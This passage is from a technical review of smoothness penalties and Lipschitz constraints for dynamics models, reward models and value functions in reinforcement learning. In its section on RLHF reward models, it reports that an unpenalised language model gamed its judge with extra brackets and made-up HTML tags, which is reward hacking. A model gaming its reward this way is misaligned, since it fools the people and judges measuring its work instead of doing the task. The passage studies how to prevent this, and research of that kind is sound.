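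Under normal conditions the penalty made almost no difference: the return on Walker was 967 with or without it, and on Quadruped it was 972 with the penalty and 968 without. The penalty helped when some conditions changed after training. With noise over 75% of each image, the return on Walker was 685 with the penalty and 447 without. With gravity reduced from 9.8 to 2, it was 679 with the penalty and 381 without. But the penalty lowered the return on Quadruped from 875 to 753 at a gravity of 6, and on Walker from 930 to 883 with noise over 25% of the image. Training on rotated images protected Walker against rotation better than the penalty did (695 against 424 at 20 degrees), but lowered its return under normal conditions to 860.

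The Walker results warrant caution because the appendix lists the same eleven baseline means for noise over the whole image as for noise over part of it, which is probably a copying error.

### Shrinking the Jacobian or matching it

A smaller Jacobian is an improvement only if the learned one is too large. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, work out what shrinking it leaves uncorrected. Let $F(x)$ be the true rate of change, $F_\theta(x)$ the learned one, and $\epsilon = F - F_\theta$. After two steps of length $\Delta t$ from the same state, the error is approximately

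$$2\Delta t\,\epsilon + \Delta t^2\big[(J_F - J_{F_\theta})F + J_{F_\theta}\,\epsilon\big]$$

Shrinking $J_{F_\theta}$ reduces the last term but can increase the mismatch $(J_F - J_{F_\theta})F$. If $J_{F_\theta}$ were zero, the mismatch would equal $J_F F$, the true system's acceleration.

Their experiments support this. A squared-Frobenius penalty with ten random probes was the worst of the methods they compared on the motion of a rigid body. It stabilised rollouts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system, but other methods did better. The strength of the Frobenius penalty was hard to choose from short validation rollouts, which may explain part of its poor result. A penalty on the mismatch itself worked on both systems. It doesn't require knowing $F$, because three consecutive states are enough to estimate the true acceleration. For an agent, the change between those states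 also depends on its actions, so the comparison would have to include them.

Janvier and colleagues prove that if the model's Jacobian differs from the true system's by at most $\epsilon_J$ in norm everywhere, the Lipschitz constants of the model and the system also differ by at most $\epsilon_J$. Training checks the difference between the Jacobians only along recorded trajectories, so the condition is an assumption everywhere else.

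A compromise is to let the penalty vary by location. JAWS, from Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, learns a tolerance $s$ at each point and penalises

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-s}\|J\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\,s$$

For a given Jacobian, the best tolerance is $s = \ln\|J\|_F^2$, which turns the penalty into $\ln\|J\|_F$ plus a constant. Doubling the norm from 10 to 20 then adds as much to the loss as doubling it from 1 to 2, so the model can stay steep in a few places. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, point out that JAWS improved rollouts but raised the one-step error from 0.009 to 0.036 on a test outside the training distribution.

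Bangera and Gupta propose measuring whether a model's Jacobian is causing its rollout error before trying to fix the Jacobian. They calculate how large the model's one-step errors would become if the true dynamics carried them forward, then divide the actual rollout error by this figure to get the amplification ratio. They fine-tuned models of four chaotic equations to match the true Jacobian. This cut the rollout error by more than 10% in only 1 of 34 runs with a ratio of at most 1.25, but in all 20 runs with a ratio of 4 or more. In the small models with low ratios, fine-tuning made the error 1.7 times larger on average. They chose the thresholds after seeing the results, although nearby thresholds separate the runs about as well.

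After fine-tuning, the rollout error was roughly the old rollout error times the factor by which the one-step error grew, divided by the ratio. If the ratio is 10 and fine-tuning doubles the one-step error, the rollout error falls to about a fifth of its old value. Adding noise to the inputs did about as well as matching the Jacobian. Matching had the lower error in 16 of 25 runs with small models, but that difference could be chance. Noise is also more practical for an agent, because both the ratio and the matching require a differentiable simulator.

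### Penalties on how successive steps combine

Rollout error depends on the product of the Jacobians, so a penalty can also target how they combine. Pervez and Locatello use random vectors $v$ to penalise

$$\|J_{t+1}J_t v - J_tJ_{t+1}v\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|J_t^\top J_t v - J_tJ_t^\top v\|^2$$

The first penalty is zero when the order of two steps makes no difference, and the second is zero when a Jacobian is normal, which makes its spectral norm equal to the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue. If both are zero for every pair of steps, the Jacobians share perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues bound how fast errors can grow. Both penalties are nonzero for the pair of matrices from an earlier section whose eigenvalues are all zero but whose product stretches one direction fourfold.

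Neither penalty limits the size of the Jacobian, since both are zero for a model that doubles every distance at each step. They can, however, be lower in units that give a tighter compounded bound. For an object moving at constant velocity, the second penalty averages 2 in the original units and 0.0002 when velocity is measured in units of 0.1, the change that greatly lowered the compounded bound.

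In the experiments, none of which involved planning, the penalties somewhat reduced one-step accuracy but greatly improved long rollouts. On a wave equation, one unpenalised network had about a quarter of the one-step error of its penalised counterpart, but its rollouts became unstable after around 100 steps, while the penalised network's rollouts stayed bounded for all 2,000. Pervez and Locatello also fine-tuned the weather model FourCastNet. Fine-tuning with the penalties improved its ten-day temperature forecasts by 41%, while fine-tuning on the same data without them roughly tripled the error.

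A loss could also penalise the size of the whole product by pushing a random vector through several steps and penalising its final length. Differentiating this takes more computation as the number of steps grows. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* computes the norm of such a product, but only to diagnose a trained model. Ainslie and colleagues used a related penalty on the one-step error after passing it through the learned Jacobian. According to Bangera and Gupta, several of their models still became unstable because the one-step errors stayed large.

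### Penalties compared with weight constraints

Only weight constraints guarantee a bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a model trained with a gradient penalty, the bound has to be calculated separately after training, and it may be no lower than it would be without the penalty. Khromov and Singh found that penalising the Jacobian at the training points hardly changed the product of the layers' weight norms, which is one such bound.

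The penalty is more precise at the points it covers. It acts on the Jacobian of the whole network, so the model doesn't lose accuracy to slack between layers or to the slope lost through ReLU under a layer-by-layer limit. It also lets the model be steep between data points, for example at a collision, where a tight global limit forces a large error. Sonigra and Kumar object to global constraints because the model may be steepest in an irrelevant region. This objection is reasonable for DreamerV3, whose imagined rollouts start from recorded experience and follow the current policy. It is weaker for a planner that searches widely, because the search may reach that region.

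Spectral normalisation takes much less computation than GPLD, because the work of power iteration doesn't grow with the batch, while GPLD evaluates its penalty at 512 states in every batch of 1,024. The difference is smaller with orthogonal layers.

Neither Sonigra and Kumar nor Fang and colleagues compared their penalty with spectral normalisation, so their gains don't show that a penalty works better. The two methods can also be combined, with a loose limit on the weights for all inputs and a one-sided penalty where the model is used. The penalty doesn't require target outputs, so training can apply it to states from the planner's own rollouts, including those of rejected plans. This would make the model less sensitive at those states, though only real data could correct its predictions there.

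## Smoothing the learned reward and the value function

The limits and penalties described so far apply mainly to the dynamics model. They also work on the reward model and the value function, but are used there for different reasons, because a rollout never feeds either network's output back into the dynamics.

### What a reward model's constant does

The value bound multiplies each state error by the reward's Lipschitz constant $K_R$ only once, so halving $K_R$ halves the bound regardless of plan length.

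A planner also searches for high predicted rewards, so it tends to pick plans that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The model then overrates the winning plan by about 3.2 on average. A small constant limits how high a false peak can rise between data points. If the model overrates a training state by at most $e$, and the true reward has constant $K_R^*$, then at a distance $d$ from that state the model overrates by at most

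$$e + (K_R + K_R^*)\,d$$

Rescaling the rewards changes $K_R$ but not the best plan, so the constant alone doesn't show how smooth a reward is. When a network learns from observed rewards, the data fix the scale. When it learns from preferences, the scale reflects the model's confidence. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Halving every score lowers a predicted probability of 88% to 73% but changes no ranking, so a gradient penalty can reduce $K_R$ just by making the model less confident. Dividing the constant by the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of states gives a fairer comparison. Scale still matters when an agent weighs reward against something else, such as a bonus for random actions.

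### Rewards with a sharp edge

Many tasks give a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 everywhere else. A reward model with a finite Lipschitz constant has to blur the edge, and its error there is at least 1/2. With $K_R = 10$ per metre, a ramp centred on the edge is 10 cm wide. A state 3 cm outside the goal then has a predicted reward of 0.2, and a planner that also penalises movement may stop there. Smoothing distorts the reward more for small goals. If the model predicts 0 everywhere outside a goal with a radius of 5 cm, a constant of 2 per metre limits the predicted reward at the centre to 0.1.

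This blur does less harm than a blurred collision in a dynamics model, because it affects the rewards of states near the edge but not the states that follow. It can even help a gradient planner. The true reward is flat outside the goal, so the planner gets no signal until its plan reaches the goal, whereas the blurred reward starts to rise 5 cm earlier. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite earlier advice to replace a "jumpy" reward with a smooth one that keeps its trends. Younger avoided the blur by leaving the goal bonus to the value network.

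### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In adversarial imitation, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's states and actions from the agent's, and the agent receives reward for behaving like the expert. In the off-policy version, the agent's examples come from a buffer of its past experience. With few demonstrations, the discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly, which leaves narrow reward peaks at the expert's data and almost no signal nearby.

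Blondé and colleagues flatten these peaks with a two-sided gradient penalty, and report that without a constraint of this kind the method learned nothing on their hardware. Two methods that normalise the scale of returns gave no improvement, and made the agent clearly worse on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. Blondé and colleagues also prove bounds on how steep the value function can become when the reward is locally Lipschitz.

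Their algorithm penalises the gradient of the discriminator's output $D$, the estimated probability that a sample came from the expert. The reward can still be much steeper than $D$. A common choice is $-\log(1-D)$, whose gradient is the gradient of $D$ divided by $1-D$, so where $D = 0.99$ the reward is 100 times as steep as $D$.

The claim that Lipschitz rewards are necessary also needs qualifying. Orsini and colleagues later trained more than 500,000 imitation agents. Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation were always among the best regularisers, but dropout, weight decay and training on mixtures of examples often matched them. Blondé and colleagues reply that these methods also encourage smoothness, but less directly. That may be true, but almost any regulariser makes a network smoother, so it is hard to separate the effect of smoothness from that of preventing overfitting.

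Spectral normalisation can replace the gradient penalty in at least one method. In *Noise-Guided Transport*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026) compare a trainable network with a frozen random one. Training lowers the mismatch $h$ between their outputs on expert data and raises it on the agent's data, and the reward is $e^{-h}$. If both networks and the function that compares their outputs have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, $h$ has a constant of at most 2, and so does the reward, because $h$ is never negative. The method matched the expert on simulated robots without a gradient penalty, while every off-policy adversarial method in the comparison needed one.

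MPAIL2 plans with a learned reward. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, use it to train a robot from recorded observations of a task, without giving it rewards or the demonstrator's actions. The reward model scores pairs of successive latent states. It is trained to raise the average score of demonstrated pairs and lower that of the robot's own pairs, with the two-sided penalty added at a coefficient of 0.1.

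Here the penalty also has to set the scale. Without it, multiplying the reward by ten would multiply the training objective by ten, and the reward would grow without limit. But a coefficient of 0.1 is too weak to hold the slope near 1. If the demonstrations lie one unit from the robot's data along a line, a linear reward with slope $w$ maximises

$$w - 0.1\,(w-1)^2$$

The best slope is 6. With a coefficient of 10, the value *Noise-Guided Transport* recommends for most of its baselines, it would be 1.05.

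The planner samples 512 seven-step plans at a time. On real robots, MPAIL2's best checkpoints succeeded in 100% of trials at pushing a block, 82% at picking up and placing one, and 55% at putting a mug on a plate. Without the planner, the rates were 64%, 16% and 4%. Both versions used the same penalty, so the comparison measures the benefit of planning, not of a smooth reward.

Han and colleagues also measured how prediction errors affect the reward. In one block-pushing run, the error in predicted reward was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode when predicting one step ahead, and 43% when predicting seven steps ahead. Seven errors of 7% would add up to 49%, so the error could have grown this much by accumulation alone, without the dynamics amplifying it.

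### Proportional rewards from a vision–language model

A vision–language model can serve as a reward model by comparing a camera image with a description of the goal. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and it is often noisy. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, propose Reward Lipschitz Regularization, which fine-tunes the image encoder while the agent learns. For each pair of states in a short window of time, the loss is

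$$\left(\frac{|\tilde r_i - \tilde r_j|}{\|\tilde s_i - \tilde s_j\| + \epsilon} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward divided by its average over the window, and $\tilde s$ is the state with each coordinate divided by its average.

This loss encourages the reward to change by the same relative amount as the state. Despite its name, it doesn't limit a Lipschitz constant. A ratio of 0 adds 1 to the loss, as a ratio of 2 does, so the loss penalises a constant reward, even though that is the smoothest one possible. Multiplying the reward by ten also leaves the loss unchanged, so it allows any Lipschitz constant in the original units. It discourages sudden spikes, but only between states in the same window.

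Exact proportionality is usually impossible. For example, three states at equal distances from one another would need three rewards that all differ by the same nonzero amount, which cannot happen. Dividing by an average also causes problems when a coordinate changes sign. If a pole's angle is 0.011 radians at one step and −0.009 at the next, the average is 0.001 and the normalised angles are 11 and −9. The normalised rewards would then have to differ by 20 to match, but two positive rewards divided by their average can never differ by more than 2. The loss may therefore push the reward to vary as much as it can near the upright position.

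Koussios and colleagues consider the loss suitable for only two of their four tasks, CartPole and MountainCar, where the distance between states gives some indication of progress. They measure the gap between the learned and true rewards with the EPIC distance, which is unaffected by rescaling and other changes that don't alter the best behaviour. On MountainCar, where this loss was the only suitable one, fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance from 0.31 to 0.23. The learned reward evidently became more accurate, but the EPIC distance can't show whether the reward became smoother, because rescaling doesn't affect it.

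### Reward models over text

For a reward model that scores chatbot responses, edit distance can replace the distance between word vectors. It counts the single-word changes needed to turn one text into another. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest change in score that any single edit can cause, and trying many edits gives a lower bound on it. But one edit can insert "not" or change the final digit of an answer, so the true reward may also have a large constant. The same problem arises with the distance between word vectors.

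*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring distance in the language model's hidden space, where responses with similar meanings should be close. The Lipschitz constant then depends on the layer chosen. Many reward models compute the score as a linear function of their last hidden state, so the constant with respect to that state is the length of the weight vector. This number is exact and easy to compute, but it leaves out how the model maps the text to that state.

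With a suitable distance, a steep reward model must be wrong. Suppose two responses are so close that their true rewards differ by at most 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then prefer the better one at most 52.5% of the time. If the reward model separates them by 2, it predicts 88%. In general, let $L$ be the true reward's constant, and let $P$ be the probability that two sampled responses are within $\delta$ of each other but have scores more than $K$ apart. If $K > L\delta$, Ackermann and colleagues prove that the model's average preference loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

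$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With $L\delta = 0.1$, $K = 2$ and $P = 0.1$, this is 0.025. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69, so even a fairly large share of false cliffs raises the guaranteed loss only slightly. They acknowledge that the true reward may itself be discontinuous in mathematics, where only one answer is correct.

### Smooth in the inputs or in the weights

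Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising $\|\nabla_\phi J\|^2$, where $\phi$ contains the weights of the language model being trained and $J$ is its average predicted reward. This gradient describes how the average reward changes with those weights. The reward model's Lipschitz constant instead describes how its score changes with the response, and the penalty doesn't affect that constant because the reward model stays fixed.

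The slope of the reward with respect to the policy's weights can differ greatly from its slope with respect to the action. Suppose a policy with a single weight $\phi$ takes the action $a = 0.01\phi$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to $\phi$ is a hundredth of the slope with respect to $a$, so a slope of 100 in $a$ becomes a slope of 1 in $\phi$. Ackermann and colleagues connect the two only under assumptions that exclude language models: continuous actions, random noise of a fixed size, and a reward whose slope changes at a limited rate.

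Applying the penalty means computing the gradient, moving the weights a short way along it, and computing the gradient again. In a test on mathematics problems, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

The baseline is the standard KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The models have 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score is the percentage of responses that a judge preferred to reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another language model supplied the reward, and the score is true accuracy.

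| Test | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems before training, so training without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve them. In the 0.5B runs, the unpenalised model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

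Ackermann and colleagues also tracked a summarisation model during training. Within each stage, the gradient norm rose and then fell. As it fell, random changes to the weights reduced the reward less, and the reward model's preference loss on the current responses also fell. This supports a link between flatness in the weights and accurate rewards, but does not measure how sensitive the reward model is to changes in text. They note that the penalty could also lead the model to a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

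### Value functions and Bellman updates

A value function learns from Bellman updates, the same kind of step as in value iteration. Each update needs the next state, which in a model-based agent often comes from the dynamics model. If the model predicts $\hat s'$ where the true next state is $s'$, and the value function has constant $L_V$, the two updates differ by at most

$$\gamma\,|V(s') - V(\hat s')| \le \gamma L_V\,\|s' - \hat s'\|$$

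With a prediction error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.99 for $L_V = 100$ and 0.099 for $L_V = 10$. The same dynamics model is therefore more useful with a smoother value function.

In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this inequality to explain why agents often do better with several dynamics models than with one. They studied MBPO, an agent that trains its policy and value function on short model rollouts. MBPO normally uses an ensemble of seven probabilistic models and picks one at random for each prediction. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the ensemble and a single deterministic model had similar squared prediction error, but the agent performed much better with the ensemble. With the ensemble, the upper bound on the value network's Lipschitz constant was also much smaller, and the gap between true and modelled updates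 was smaller.

They suggest that the ensemble smooths the value function by scattering its predictions. The update then averages the value over nearby next states. For example, averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 turns a jump of height 1 into a curve whose slope is at most about 4.

If smoothing makes a value function's Lipschitz constant too small, the function can't fit its targets. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on the final value error that includes a term proportional to $L_V^2$ and a fitting error that grows as the allowed constant shrinks. On an inverted pendulum, the fitting error fell sharply as they raised the limit on the constant from 100 to 1,000, and the agent did best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000. The bound is useful mainly for showing this trade-off, because its leading factor, $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, is 19,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

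The proof also seems to have a gap, because it treats a bound on the average prediction error as a bound on each error. A model that is off by 1 on one transition in a hundred and exact on the rest has an average error of 0.01. If $L_V$ holds globally, using the mean squared error instead avoids the problem, since the mean squared gap between updates is at most $\gamma^2 L_V^2$ times the mean squared prediction error.

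### One smooth value function against an ensemble

Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of smoothing the value network while using a single deterministic dynamics model. The first clips the spectral norm of each weight matrix at a chosen limit. The second searches for a small adversarial change to the state, up to 0.1 per coordinate, that changes the value a lot, and penalises the squared change in value. They used one gradient-based step for this search, and 20 steps did no better.

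The table shows the average return over eight runs, using the best setting for each method and task. The labels in the original table conflict with the text, so the first two columns are labelled here on the assumption that the original lists the single model first and the probabilistic ensemble second. The original also gives identical spectral-normalisation results for Walker and Ant. At least one must be wrong, so both are omitted here.

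| Task | Single model | Ensemble | Single model, adversarial noise | Single model, spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,236 | 4,385 | 4,515 | |
| HalfCheetah | 10,519 | 10,648 | 10,982 | 10,763 |
| Ant | 1,684 | 4,290 | 4,592 | |
| Humanoid | 468 | 4,235 | 5,123 | 712 |
| Hopper | 2,432 | 3,278 | 3,213 | 3,364 |

With adversarial noise, a single model matched or slightly beat the ensemble. Choosing the best of three penalty strengths for each task gave the method an advantage, but the middle strength alone still beat the ensemble on four of the five tasks, by 3% to 7%. The method took about three quarters of the ensemble's running time.

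Spectral normalisation worked on the easier tasks but failed on Humanoid. The limits were loose, since the value network has three weight matrices and a limit of 20 on each allows a norm product of 8,000. On Walker, Zheng and colleagues had to lower the limit to 10 to make the gap between updates as small as it was with adversarial noise, and performance then dropped well below that of the noise method. They conclude that the value function needs to be smooth only where the model's predictions are uncertain, and that a global limit needlessly reduces accuracy elsewhere.

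Two details weaken the case against ensembles. These experiments used only single-step model rollouts, so they don't show whether a single model would still match an ensemble when errors compound over many steps. An agent can also use disagreement among an ensemble's members as a measure of uncertainty, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is lost with a single model.

Their explanation of the ensemble's success is also uncertain. If scattered predictions help by smoothing the value function, random noise should help too. But on Walker, uniform random noise was only slightly better than no noise and far worse than adversarial noise. The ensemble may still help this way, because its predictions scatter most where the model is uncertain, while uniform noise has the same spread everywhere.

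### Spectral normalisation as a change to the optimiser

A regulariser can improve an agent for reasons unrelated to smoothness. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied spectral normalisation to Atari agents that learn values without a dynamics model. They normalised only the layer before the output. Across 54 games, this raised the average score of the agent C51 from 779% to 1,073% of the human level. Rainbow, which adds several other improvements to C51, averaged 855%. For the simpler agent DQN, spectral normalisation raised the average from 358% to 720%.

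Limiting one layer doesn't limit the network's Lipschitz constant, because the other layers can grow. In a ReLU network, the output layer can undo the normalisation exactly by multiplying its weights by the same factor. Gogianu and colleagues therefore trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of the games and measured smoothness as the largest gradient of the value with respect to the state, over 100,000 recorded steps of play for each combination of game and network. Normalised networks were often steeper than unnormalised ones and still played better. The link between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout. A carefully tuned gradient penalty, which targets smoothness directly, made no difference at best and usually hurt performance.

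Gogianu and colleagues argue that spectral normalisation helps mainly by changing how the network trains. The network uses $W/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the spectral norm of the stored matrix $W$. The optimiser Adam takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient. A step of size $\eta$ in $W$ therefore changes $W/\rho$ by about $\eta/\rho$, so the layer learns more slowly as its stored weights grow. When they made a similar change to the updates and left the network unnormalised, they recovered most of the improvement. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports that such changes to the optimiser sometimes did better than spectral normalisation.

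Normalising every layer made the agents perform worse. Gogianu and colleagues point out that true values need not be smooth. In Pong, one movement decides the point when the ball is close to the paddle, but the same movement a moment earlier may not matter, so nearly identical states can have very different values.

These agents learn from real transitions, so they have no model error for a smooth value function to reduce. The results therefore don't contradict Zheng and colleagues, who added both of their regularisers to a model-free agent and found much smaller gains than in MBPO. But the results offer another explanation for any improvement from spectral normalisation, including in a dynamics or reward model. To separate the two effects, one could train two versions of the same model-based agent, one with normalised weights and one with only the matching change to the updates, and compare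 their returns and measured sensitivity.
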